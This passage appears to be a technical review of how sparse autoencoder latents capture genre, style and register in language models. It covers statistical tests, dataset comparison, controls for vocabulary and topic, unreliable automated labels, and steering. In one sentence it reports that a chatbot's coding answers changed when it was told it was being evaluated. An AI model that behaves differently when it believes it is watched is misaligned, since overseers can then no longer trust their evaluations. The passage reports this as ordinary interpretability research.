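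| Active in | Difference | Precision | Recall | F1 | $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 informal, 60 formal | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| 990 informal, 750 formal | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The two latents tie on difference in frequency. The first has higher precision, and the second does better on the other scores. The first behaves like a detector of some informal marker that most informal texts lack. The second fires on nearly all texts, so how strongly it fires may be more informative than whether it fires. Precision also depends on the mix of texts. In a corpus with nine formal texts for every informal one, the first latent would have 300 correct hits and 540 false ones, and its precision would fall from 0.83 to 0.36.

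All of these scores measure latents one at a time. If five latents fire on the same slang words, all five will rank high, although four of them add nothing. A sparse probe instead fits one classifier to many latents together and limits how many it may use. Some researchers, including Bhalla and colleagues, preselect a few latents by their difference in means. Others fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which drives most of the weights to zero. The result is a short list with little overlap, but a latent with zero weight may still be informative, because the probe may have kept a near-duplicate instead.

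### Chance hits in a large dictionary

The larger dictionaries in the public suites have 131,072 latents. Even if none of them were related to register, a test with a 1% false positive rate ($p < 0.01$) would flag about 1,300 of them, enough to fill a list of the top 100.

With 1,000 texts on each side, a latent that is active in 300 informal texts and 60 formal ones has a split far more lopsided than chance would produce. With 50 on each side, the same proportions give 15 and 3. If a latent is active in 18 of the 100 texts and its activity is unrelated to register, the probability of a split at least this lopsided towards the informal side is about 0.0017. A dictionary of 131,072 such latents would contain about 217 with a split like this by chance.

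Label permutation is the more direct remedy. The researcher shuffles the labels "informal" and "formal" among the texts, rescores every latent, and records the highest score in the whole dictionary. After a thousand shuffles, the threshold is set at the score that only 5% of these maxima exceed. If no latent were related to formality, the dictionary's highest score would pass this threshold only one time in twenty. Because each text keeps all its activations, the shuffles preserve the correlations between latents. The shuffling must also match how the texts were collected. If each formal text is a rewrite of an informal one, labels should be swapped only within pairs, and if ten texts share an author, they should be relabeled as a group.

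This threshold is strict, since it guards against even one false hit. Researchers who can tolerate a few often control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false hits among all the hits they report. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, does this with Model-X knockoffs, a method from statistics:

1. For each latent, generate a fake copy, the knockoff. The fakes have the same correlations with one another and with the other latents as the originals do, but the labels play no part in making them.
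2. Fit an L1 logistic regression to the originals and the fakes together.
3. For each latent $j$, compute $W_j$, the size of the original's weight minus the size of the fake's weight.
4. Keep the latents with $W_j$ at or above a threshold $\tau$.

An irrelevant latent is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it. The number of latents with strongly negative scores is therefore an estimate of how many false hits lie among the strongly positive ones. Write $N_{+}(t)$ for the number of latents that score $t$ or more, and $N_{-}(t)$ for the number that score $-t$ or less. For a target rate $q$, the threshold $\tau$ is the smallest $t$ at which

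$$\frac{1 + N_{-}(t)}{N_{+}(t)} \le q$$

Enkhbayar applied this to sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews, with an SAE for layer 3 of Pythia-70M. The method needs a good estimate of how all the latents correlate, and 4,096 sentences are far too few to estimate this for 32,768 latents, so he kept the 512 with the highest mean activation. With $q$ at 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. By the formula, at most 11 latents can have scored −0.158 or lower.

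Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry information about sentiment and that the rest are noise. It doesn't follow that the rest are noise, because knockoffs limit false positives but can still miss informative latents, and the L1 penalty can discard a good latent that resembles another. He also interprets the most negative scores as a sign of misleading latents, although irrelevant latents are expected to produce negative scores by chance. The reported effect size of 1.79 between selected and rejected latents means little, because he selected the latents using the same scores.

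The 10% rate depends on the fakes being realistic, but Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-shaped distribution, whereas real activations are never negative and are mostly zero. The filter may also remove genre latents before the test. A latent for sonnets, for example, would have a low mean activation in almost any corpus. Rare latents can still pass, since the third-highest score went to one that was active on only 5.2% of inputs. The only accuracy he reports, 77.4%, was measured on the training data.

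Neither remedy protects against a confound. If the informal texts are shorter, or more often about football, latents for length or football will pass both tests, because they really are associated with the labels.

### Comparing datasets with a reader model

The largest demonstration of this kind of search uses SAEs to study texts rather than the model that reads them. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026) pass every document through the same "reader model", Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, regardless of who or what wrote it. They encode the activations at layer 50 with an SAE that Goodfire trained on a million chatbot conversations. Taking each latent's highest activation in a document turns the document into a list of 65,536 numbers, one per latent. An ordinary text embedding is also a list of numbers, but 61,521 of these latents have automatically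 generated labels that a person can read.

To compare two datasets, Jiang and colleagues take the share of documents in which each latent fires in one dataset and subtract its share in the other. When there are several datasets, they subtract the highest share among the others. They first tested this on known differences. For tone, GPT-4o rewrote 500 chatbot answers in each of 13 tones. For film genre, they compared descriptions of films in one genre with 500 descriptions from outside it. GPT-5 then scored how well the labels of the top five latents matched the known difference, giving 1 for a match, 0.5 for a related idea and 0 for neither.

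| Known difference | Average score, SAE | Average score, GPT-5 asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Film genre | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The top latent for the casual tone was labeled "Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns". The top latent for the "imaginative" tone was about groups gathering to tell stories, and it scored 0. The tone test is better evidence about style than the film test, because each rewrite keeps the content of the original answer. Descriptions of action films and of romances belong to the same genre of text, the plot summary, and differ mainly in topic.

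The method did worse with smaller SAEs. With Gemma Scope SAEs for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, it recovered some of the known differences, and it did better with 65,000 latents than with 16,000.

Jiang and colleagues then looked for unknown differences between chatbots. They gave the same 1,000 prompts to each model, relabelled the 200 latents with the largest differences, and had a language model condense them into at most ten hypotheses. They also used a language model to judge whether each response had each property. Compared with nine other leading models of 2025, Grok-4 stood out for closing with offers of further help, which it did 46 percentage points more often than the runner-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro stood out by 51 points for opening with phrases like "Of course!", and GPT-OSS-120B by 38 points for putting information in tables. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was being evaluated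 made its answers to coding problems 18 points more likely to have an academic tone with formal definitions.

The same method can follow a series of models. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, OpenAI's models increasingly gave explanations that acknowledge trade-offs, and in role-play they increasingly described objects as if they were alive. (Detecting machine-written text is a separate task with its own methods.)

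The baselines had a language model compare the responses to each prompt directly, then summarise or cluster the differences it noticed. Hypotheses from the SAE showed larger differences on average. When one model faced many others, they also survived the judge's check more often. In comparisons of just two sets of responses the methods were about equal on that check, and the SAE's hypotheses together covered the same share of responses or slightly less. The SAE needed fewer tokens throughout:

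| Comparison | SAE | Language model, summarised | Language model, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against the other leading models | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna-7B | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Prompts that mention evaluation or deployment against none | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

The saving is largest in the first row because the reader model processes each response once and every later comparison reuses the result. However, token counts don't measure monetary cost, and most of the SAE's tokens in that row went through a model with 70 billion parameters.

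The frequency formula doesn't correct for length, so a model that writes longer answers will have more latents active per answer. The judge's check removes bad labels but not this bias, because a longer answer is also more likely to show any given property. A hypothesis also needed a difference of only one percentage point to count as valid. For a property found in about 10% of 1,000 independent responses per model, chance alone routinely produces differences that large. The differences of 40 or 50 points are too large to be explained by chance.

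### Clustering and retrieval by property

A readable embedding also lets a researcher discard the parts that concern topic. To cluster texts by style, Jiang and colleagues keep only the latents whose labels resemble a phrase such as "step by step reasoning". They mark each one as active or inactive in each text, then measure the similarity of two texts as the number of latents active in both divided by the number active in either. On 960 synthetic news paragraphs that varied in topic, sentiment, time frame and writing style, this method separated the texts by each property better than ordinary embeddings did. Ordinary embeddings mostly grouped the paragraphs by topic, whichever property the researchers asked for.

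Clustering 1,000 solutions to school mathematics problems by ordinary embeddings produced groups of problems about money, time and counting objects. Clustering by the filtered SAE embedding produced groups of solutions structured with "First" and "Then", solutions linked by "so" and "since", and solutions that were plain calculation. Given only the descriptions of these clusters, a language model assigned 55% to 75% of the texts to the correct cluster.

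Style clusters can be shallow. With all latents included, film descriptions fell into groups such as those that start with "A" or "An" and those that start by naming the main character. (The accuracies printed for these clusters match those for the ordinary embedding's clusters exactly, so one set was probably copied by mistake.) The method also failed to recover the human labels in two collections of tweets, one labeled for sentiment and the other for emotion. The method weights every latent equally, so if a dictionary has many latents for sadness and few for surprise, the clusters may separate kinds of sadness rather than different emotions.

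Jiang and colleagues also searched for correlations between latents. In the Pile, a large mixed corpus, latents for questions and answers tended to occur in the same documents as latents for software. These documents came from the StackExchange forums, where a genre and a topic occur together, which makes it difficult to isolate the genre. The search can also find rarer combinations. When the researchers planted ten texts that discuss the rules of baseball in slang among 990 others, the SAE search linked slang with baseball rules, whereas a language model given the whole set found such planted links only on some runs.

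To test retrieval, the researchers wrote 30 to 50 queries for each of six collections of 10,000 texts. The queries describe properties such as a story's use of archaic language or its breaking of the fourth wall. The method finds latents whose labels match the query, has a language model rank them by relevance, and scores each text by a weighted sum of their activations. The strongest baseline has a language model write example phrases and then finds texts with similar OpenAI embeddings. The table gives mean average precision, which is 1 when every relevant text ranks above every irrelevant one.

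| Collection | OpenAI embedding with example phrases | SAE | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 0.412 | 0.361 | 0.470 |
| Chatbot responses | 0.373 | 0.418 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.333 | 0.409 | 0.396 |
| The Pile | 0.446 | 0.443 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.524 | 0.529 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.406 | 0.468 | 0.496 |

The SAE does clearly better than the ordinary embedding on three collections, worse on one and about the same on two. Combining the two methods improves results on everything except reasoning traces, so they seem to find different texts. In a search for responses stuck in a loop, the ordinary embedding returned text about loops and memory problems, while the SAE returned text that repeated itself. This difference is the SAE's main appeal for style researchers, because a text rarely mentions the style it is written in.

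Results vary a lot between queries. On the Pile, the SAE scored 0.945 for texts in question-and-answer format, against 0.513 for the baseline. For brief chatbot responses, it scored 0.434, against 0.657 for the baseline. The latent that best matched that query was labeled as being about requests for brevity rather than brief text. Max pooling may also have lowered the score, since no single token marks a text as short.

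### Known contrasts and open-ended searches

A search that starts from informal and formal texts can only find latents for a contrast chosen in advance. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are more useful for discovering unknown concepts, such as what makes a headline attract readers, than for acting on known ones, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs.

Peng and colleagues base their case partly on two studies in which SAEs did poorly. In a study by Kantamneni and colleagues with 113 classification tasks, classifiers built on SAE latents did no better than classifiers built on the model's own activations. In a study by Wu and colleagues with 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected concepts better than an SAE did. Peng and colleagues' explanation is that an SAE only approximates the model's activations, so it gives a classifier less information. These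 results seem to conflict with *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, where latents did beat a probe. Pooling may explain part of the conflict, because Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token of each text, while the signs of a genre or style are spread over the whole text.

The main success they cite is a method by Movva and colleagues, a group that includes several of the same researchers. It trains an SAE on embeddings of whole texts, so it needs no pooling. It then selects the latents that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline or the party of a speaker in Congress, and has a language model describe them. Its hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from topic models, word counts or direct prompting, and human raters found them more helpful. Several latents in dictionaries trained on these texts concern manner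 more than subject, such as those for direct requests or demands in headlines and for phrases that emphasise negation in speeches.

Jiang and colleagues' results only partly fit the distinction between known and unknown concepts. Film genre and tone were both known contrasts, but asking GPT-5 directly beat the SAE only on genre. The SAE's clearest advantage came from the open-ended comparison of many chatbots, which does fit the distinction. Peng and colleagues say that SAEs may still prove useful for known concepts, and they acknowledge the view that the most important problems involve such concepts.

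Their most practical advice is to have people or a language model annotate the texts for a concept once a latent has suggested it, after which the latent is no longer needed. A latent that misses half the informal texts can still point to informality, and the annotations will show how common informality is. Annotating new texts also reduces the multiple-testing problem, because a search through 131,072 latents that ends in ten hypotheses leaves only ten tests to run. Jiang and colleagues annotated the same responses they had searched, which tests the descriptions but doesn't independently check whether the patterns arose by chance.

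## Telling style apart from vocabulary, syntax and subject matter

A latent that separates contracts from stories may represent contracts, or it may instead fire on the word "hereby", numbered clauses, passives, anything to do with property, or a header that one website adds to its documents. Any of these latents could rank high in a search, and its automated label might well mention contracts. Researchers therefore need controls that separate the genre from what usually comes with it.

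### Text about a genre and text in it

Neuronpedia, a website that publishes latents with their labels and activation data, lists a latent in layer 7 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million parameters. Its two automated labels are "mentions of genres or types of media" and "references to specific film genres". Neuronpedia also multiplies the latent's decoder direction by the model's output matrix (a vocabulary projection) to find the tokens it makes more likely, which include "fiction", "conventions", "tropes" and "genres". These words are common in criticism but rare in science fiction stories, so the latent seems to represent genre as a topic.

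Neuronpedia also has a latent from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B labelled "topics related to various genres of literature and their characteristics". Its vocabulary projection doesn't help here, because the top tokens include "cart", "Uncategorized" and "treeNode".

Neuronpedia shows no activating passages for either latent, but it lists their densities, 0.022% and 0.012% of tokens. Even if stories made up only 0.1% of the sampled text, a latent that fired throughout them would be active on about 0.1% of tokens, several times the density of either latent. So neither is likely to fire throughout fiction in general, although either could fire throughout some rare genre.

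A direct test needs four kinds of text:

| | Names a genre | Names no genre |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Mara shut the fantasy novel and heard the stairs creak. | Mara shut the window and heard the stairs creak. |
| Not fiction | The library has moved its fantasy novels upstairs. | The library has moved its printers upstairs. |

A latent for mentions of genre should fire in the left column, and a latent for fiction should fire in the top row, including on words like "stairs". Real test texts would need to be much longer, since one sentence gives the model little evidence that the text is fiction. How often a latent fires is a better score than its maximum activation, because a single use of the word "fantasy" could produce a high maximum in both cells on the left.

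### Rival explanations and their controls

The simplest alternative explanation is that a latent responds to particular words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this explanation on latents that seem to represent reasoning. They took the 100 latents with the highest Cohen's $d$ between reasoning texts and other texts, and found the tokens that most activated each one. They then inserted three of these tokens, or a few short phrases, into texts with no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of the latents activated after such insertions. For the remaining latents, a language model wrote texts that activated them despite containing no reasoning, and paraphrases of reasoning texts that did not activate them, and no latent passed every test.

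Inserted words can also be evidence of a genre, so a latent that tracks contracts might activate on "hereby" in a recipe. Checking which tokens activate the latent helps separate the two explanations. If only "hereby" does, the latent tracks the word, but if the latent stays active for the next fifty tokens, the model may have briefly represented the recipe as a contract.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why SAEs might favour telltale words. Suppose the activation for some kind of text has a steady cue of strength $a$ along one direction, plus a part of strength $b$ spread at random over $m$ other directions, because people can write such a text in many ways. Even with a perfect dictionary, an L1 penalty $\lambda$ shrinks each coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets the smallest to zero. The expected share of the spread-out part's energy (its squared length) that survives is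 at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

With $a$ and $b$ at 1 and $\lambda$ at 0.4, the cue keeps 64% of its energy however large $m$ is. The spread-out part keeps at most 48% when $m$ is 25 and at most 5% when $m$ is 100. But the model assumes that only the cue is steady. If attention builds up a running signal of genre along one direction, an SAE could keep that signal as easily as it keeps the cue.

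Two further ways to control for vocabulary are to test the same word in two senses and to paraphrase. A latent that fires on "slaps" in both "this song slaps" and "he slaps the table" tracks the word rather than the slang. A latent for casual style should stay on when a casual passage is rewritten with different casual words and turn off when the same passage is rewritten formally. The formal rewrite and the original form a minimal pair.

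If people wrote the casual text in each pair and GPT-4o rewrote it formally, every formal text is also machine-written, so a latent for machine-written prose will look like one for formality. Having the model rewrite both texts removes most of this difference.

To control for punctuation and layout, a researcher can change the format and keep the words, for example by stripping the clause numbers from a contract or breaking a news report into lines like a poem. This can't fully separate layout from genre in forms such as the haiku, where line breaks are part of the convention, but it shows whether the latent activates without them.

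Syntax is harder to treat as a confound, because grammar is part of what distinguishes Biber's registers. A latent for passives will separate academic prose from conversation by picking up one real marker of the difference. Changing one marker at a time tests whether a latent represents something broader. A latent for academic prose should stay on when an academic passage is rewritten in the active voice, and it should stay off for a text message like "lol my bike was stolen".

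Topic calls for a crossed design, in which every form occurs with every topic. The figures below are invented mean activations.

| Latent | Tenancy agreement | Story about tenants | Contract for a sea voyage | Story about a sea voyage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Housing | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Comparing only tenancy agreements with sea stories would give the same activations for both latents, 1.2 on the agreements and 0.1 on the stories. Across all four kinds of text, changing the form but keeping the topic shifts the contract latent's activation by 1.05 on average and the housing latent's by 0.05.

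Natural corpora rarely contain every combination of genre and topic. *BERT Goes Off-Topic* (2023) works around this by training a genre classifier on documents that lack a topic, such as medicine, and testing it on documents where that topic is prominent. The baseline is a second classifier trained with the topic present. *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection* (2024) applies the same test to large language models that learn the task from a few examples in the prompt. A researcher could adapt the test to SAEs by choosing genre latents without using any medical texts, then checking whether those latents still identify genre in medical texts.

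Finally, the data may come from sources that differ in irrelevant ways. All the contracts might be from one website, with its own headers, quotation marks and scanning errors. Latents for these quirks would pass a permutation test but should fail on contracts from a different website. Researchers should therefore reserve at least one source for testing.

### One topic in several forms

A series of posts on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, tries a crossed design on a small scale. *A black box made less opaque part 1* looks for latents in GPT-2 Small that specialise in categories such as Python code, mathematics, formal English and social media posts. It also records two easy mistakes. The experimenter at first included the padding used to equalise text lengths, which diluted the activations, and averaged the residual vectors over each text before encoding them.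 SAEs are trained on the vectors of single tokens, so these averages were unlike the training data. Encoding each token before averaging revealed more latents that specialise in a category.

*A black box made less opaque part 2* uses 241 matched sets of short texts, written with help from a language model. Each set presents the same content in two or three forms, for a total of 688 texts in 20 combinations of topic and form.

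| Category | Examples of the same content in three forms |
|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 8-3 / Eight minus three / Three less than eight |
| Social media | "this slaps fr fr" with emoji / the same without emoji / This is really good |
| Formal English | Pursuant to Article 12, Section 3 of the aforementioned statute. / According to Article 12, Section 3 of the law. / Based on what the law says. |

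A latent's specialist score for a form is the number of texts in that form on which its activation reaches 5, minus the number of texts from other categories on which it does. The experimenter listed the five latents with the highest scores for each form and compared the lists for different forms of the same topic. The comparison used Jaccard similarity, the number of shared latents divided by the number of distinct latents in the two lists, which Jiang and colleagues also used to cluster texts. The mean was 0.13, slightly above the 0.11 (1/9) that two lists score when they have one latent in common.

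*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* repeats the comparison with the same texts and adds Gemma 2 9B. It also uses cosine similarity to compare the full lists of latent activations.

| Measure | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean overlap of specialists | 0.151 | 0.181 |
| Pairs of forms with no specialist in common | 6 of 19 | 7 of 19 |
| Similarity of all latents, same topic in different forms | 0.503 | 0.825 |
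| Similarity of all latents, different topics | 0.137 | 0.695 |

The posts conclude that specialist latents track syntax, while the whole set of latents groups texts by meaning. "Surface form" would be more accurate than "syntax", because the forms also differ in symbols, emoji, vocabulary and, in one category, language. In GPT-2 Small, the two worded forms of arithmetic, which differ mainly in syntax, have the same top specialist, while the version in symbols has a different one.

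The posts also compare the overlap with 1.0, the score for perfect detectors of meaning. Two random sets of five from GPT-2's 24,576 latents would almost never share a member, so a mean overlap of 0.151 suggests that some specialists do respond to the topic, or at least to words that the forms share.

These experiments provide little evidence about genre. Many of the texts are only a few words long, too short for a passage-level latent to build up. There are about 34 texts per form, all written for the experiments. Three of the seven categories (formal, conversational and social media) are closer to registers than topics, so grouping "by topic" partly means grouping by register. The experimenter has low confidence that the GPT-2 results extend to modern models, and moderate confidence that the later results do. The most useful result may be a failed replication, in which specialists chosen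 with the texts from part 1 mostly responded weakly to new texts in part 2. This suggests they had depended on the original wording.

### Why automated labels overstate generality

To label a latent, researchers give a language model passages that activate it and ask for a short description. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), GPT-4.1 received the 40 passages with the highest activations, each with 32 tokens of context. A model then judged from the label alone which sentences activate the latent, a test called detection scoring. Labelling and scoring 540 latents cost about $50, $45 of it for scoring. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a variant that draws passages from the whole range of activations. In this variant, a model uses the label to simulate the activations, and the score is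 the correlation between the simulated and real activations.

Labels made from top passages are often too broad. If a latent fires only on "indemnify", its top 40 passages may all come from contracts, and it could easily be labeled "contract language". Detection scoring may not catch the error. Suppose the test has 50 passages that activate the latent and 50 random ones, one of which is a contract. A judge using the label "contract language" would classify 99 of the 100 correctly, but only 50 if the random passages were replaced with contracts that lack the word.

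*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also notes that scoring can depend so heavily on recall that broad labels do well even when they are inaccurate. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) says that explanations fail mainly by being too specific or too generic, as when a unit that fires only on dogs is labelled "animals".

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of misleading labels. Neuronpedia had described one latent in terms of web development instructions, but the latent responds to the programming language Dart, and texts written from the description did not activate it at all. Another latent was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but fires on one word, "Hates", in film titles.

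Larger SAEs make this worse. *FADE* (2025) found many inaccurate Neuronpedia descriptions for a Gemma Scope SAE with 65,000 latents. It also found that a slightly wrong description is more likely to fail in a larger SAE, where each latent is more specific.

Scores can be high for reasons unrelated to the label. In a test called fuzzing, a language model receives passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks fit the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reanalysed 1,001 such runs for 500 latents of GPT-2 Small. A rule that checked only whether the middle token was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models given the labels reached 0.838.

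A low score is also ambiguous, as *DECODE* (2026) points out, because the problem may be the latent or the model that described it. One response is to test labels before accepting them. The agent in *SAGE* (2025) proposes several explanations for a latent, tests them against the latent's activations and revises them.

### Feature sensitivity

Another response is to do without labels. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how reliably a latent fires on new texts that resemble its activating examples. Their main test used the Gemma Scope SAE with a million latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

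1. They sampled 10,000 latents and searched 2 million tokens of text for passages that activate them.
2. For each latent, they took 15 passages, ten with the highest activations and five sampled from the rest with a preference for stronger ones. They cut each passage to the activating token and ten tokens on either side.
3. GPT-4.1-mini wrote ten new texts from these examples, without seeing a label.
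4. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

Early trials included automated labels in the prompt, but this made the new texts less likely to activate the latent. Tian and colleagues attributed this to the labels sometimes being too general and imprecise. The result is further evidence that labels overstate what a latent covers.

Most latents scored well, but of the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. To check whether the new texts were poor examples, people rated 62 that had failed to activate their latent, along with genuine activating passages, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the new texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the genuine passages. Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from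 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 with a million, which is consistent with feature splitting and absorption.

The method is poorly suited to genre latents. Tian and colleagues kept only the 2,061 of the 10,000 latents that appeared often enough and still fired on at least 90% of their shortened passages. A latent that needs a hundred tokens of a contract before it fires would fail this filter, and Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may favour simpler latents. High sensitivity also doesn't prove that a latent is general. If every example contains "indemnify", GPT-4.1-mini will probably put the word in its new texts too, and a latent that tracks only that word will get a perfect score.

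### Checking a topic latent

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, present SAEfarer, a tool that illustrates some of these checks. Their example model sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. They trained an SAE on one of the model's layers, with 6,144 latents, eight of them active at each token.

One latent fires on statistics from sporting events. SAEfarer displays its top passages and a confusion matrix, a table that compares the model's predicted topics with the true ones for the articles that activate the latent. Most of these articles are about sport, and the model classifies them correctly. The model also gives Sports a high probability whether the latent's activation is weak or strong. A user can type in new text to see whether the latent fires.

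The matrix can't separate the topic of sport from the form of a results line, because the two occur together in the news. A first test would be to give the model a company's quarterly figures and a match report without numbers. A latent for the form might fire on the figures, while one for sport should fire on the match report.

A label based only on a latent's top passages can also be too narrow, the opposite of the "indemnify" case. The strongest activations of another latent are all on the Space Shuttle, but its weaker ones include "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space, and the USS *Enterprise*. (Kerrigan and colleagues take this for the aircraft carrier, but the passage, "like something from the uss enterprise", sounds more like *Star Trek*.) A third latent fires most strongly on nuclear weapons and more weakly on international conflict in general.

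Five PhD students familiar with SAEs each spent 30 minutes using the tool on the news model. They often wanted to see whole articles because the short passages did not always make clear what a latent represented. A passage copied into the test box could also produce different activations than it had in the original article, because the surrounding text was missing. This would be a serious problem for a genre latent, so test passages would need to include enough of the document to make its genre clear.

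## Testing a latent by steering the model's output

A latent can fire on casual text without affecting how casually the model writes. Its activation shows that the residual stream holds some information about the text at that point, but later layers may not use that information, or may read it along a different direction. To test whether the latent affects the model's writing, researchers change its contribution while the model runs and examine the output.

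Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, attribute the gap to each latent having two sets of weights. The encoder weights $w_i$ read from the residual stream, and the decoder direction $d_i$ writes back to it. SAE training does not guarantee that adding $d_i$ to the residual stream will make the model produce the kind of text on which the latent fires.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) amplified two latents in Gemma 2. One, at layer 8, fires on the word "primary". Amplifying it after the words "She saw a" had no visible effect at moderate strengths, and a high strength made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The other, at layer 22, promotes the word "hair", although none of the tokens that activate it most strongly are forms of that word. Amplifying it moderately produced a coherent sentence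 about a girl with messy hair.

### Adding, clamping and ablating

The simplest form of steering adds a multiple of the decoder direction to the residual vector at every token:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

Clamping instead sets the latent's activation to a chosen value $c$, whatever it was before:

$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

Ablating a latent means clamping it to zero, which removes only its contribution. The table shows how far each intervention moves the vector along $d_i$ at two tokens, with $\alpha$ and $c$ both set to 10.

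| Intervention | Token where the latent is at 6 | Token where the latent is at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | +10 | +10 |
| Clamping | +4 | +10 |
| Ablating | −6 | 0 |

Adding and clamping test whether a direction can produce a style. Ablation tests whether the model was relying on that direction in a particular text, so ablating a latent has no effect at tokens where it is inactive. A latent can pass one test and fail the other. If feature splitting has divided formality among ten latents, ablating one may change very little, because the other nine still represent formality. Strong steering may produce formal prose by moving the residual stream to a state that ordinary text never reaches, which would be weak evidence of how the model normally writes formally.

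The formulas above leave the SAE's reconstruction error in the vector. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, preserve it explicitly by computing the error, editing the latent, decoding, and adding the error back. Arad and colleagues pass on only the edited reconstruction. This also removes whatever the SAE did not capture, so the proper baseline is a run with the unedited reconstruction.

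### Input-side and output-side evidence

Vocabulary projection, which Neuronpedia uses to list the tokens that a latent promotes, estimates the latent's effect without running the model on any text. With $W_U$ for the output matrix, which has one column per token, and LN for the normalisation that the model applies before its output, the scores are

$$\ell_i = W_U^\top\, \mathrm{LN}(d_i)$$

Liu and Deng also multiply the encoder weights by the model's token embeddings. This input-side projection identifies the tokens most likely to activate the latent.

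Liu and Deng counted the latents whose top tokens form a coherent group, such as spellings of one word. In Llama-3.1-8B, almost no early-layer latents qualify on the output side, but over half do at the final layer. On the input side, many latents in the earliest layers qualify, but hardly any do after the first third of the model. In Gemma 2, the two sides give similar results, partly because the model uses the same matrix for input and output tokens. Averaged over layers, about a quarter of Gemma 2's latents qualify on the output side, though this figure depends on thresholds that Liu and Deng set by inspection.

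They then checked the projections by ablation, pairing each coherent latent with a control that had the same decoder norm and fired at the same position. Removing the coherent latent changed the associated token's score more than removing the control did in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer.

Arad and colleagues turn the two kinds of evidence into scores. The input score is the share of a latent's top activating tokens that also appear among the 20 tokens it promotes most. For the output score, they amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find which of those 20 tokens the model now ranks highest. If $p$ is that token's probability, $r$ its rank and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, they compute

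$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p$$

and subtract the same quantity for the model without steering. In a sample of 100 latents per layer, the first half of the network had mostly high input scores and output scores near zero. The last third had the opposite, and few latents anywhere scored high on both.

Both methods test for particular words, so they are less reliable for style. A latent that made the model write longer sentences or more passives might not promote any recognisable group of tokens. It could also work through attention, by changing which earlier tokens later positions attend to. Liu and Deng measure this effect separately because vocabulary projection can't detect it. A projection with no clear pattern is therefore weak evidence against a style latent, and one that lists slang words is good evidence only that the latent promotes those words.

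### How strong the push should be

Presa and de Oliveira (2026), in *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, use steering coefficients of 8 to 14 in Llama-3.1-8B and 200 to 1,200 in Gemma 2 9B. They attribute the gap mainly to decoder norms, which range from 0.87 to 2.14 for the Llama latents they list and are exactly 1 in Gemma. But the vector they add is

$$v = \frac{\alpha}{\|d_i\|}\, d_i$$

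Dividing by the decoder norm gives $v$ length $\alpha$ in both models. Even without this division, the decoder norms would be too small to explain the gap, since 14 × 2.14 is only about 30.

A likelier explanation is that Gemma's residual vectors are much longer. Each layer normalises the residual vector before reading it, so the effect of adding a steering vector depends on its length relative to the residual vector. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 10 to a residual vector of length 10 turns it by 45 degrees, but the same addition to a residual vector of length 300 turns it by about 2 degrees. Jørgensen and Hansen clamped latents in Gemma 2 9B to values between 100 and 575, which suggests that the large numbers come from the model rather than from one team's procedure. Confirming the explanation would require the typical length of the residual vectors at the two steered layers, which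 can't be worked out from the coefficients and norms alone.

Researchers can avoid the problem by measuring strength in units of normal activation. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a steering factor by the latent's largest recorded activation. This scale is more natural for passage-level latents, because a constant push resembles their usual behaviour. Holding a token-in-context latent at its maximum on every token creates a state that would never occur in ordinary use.

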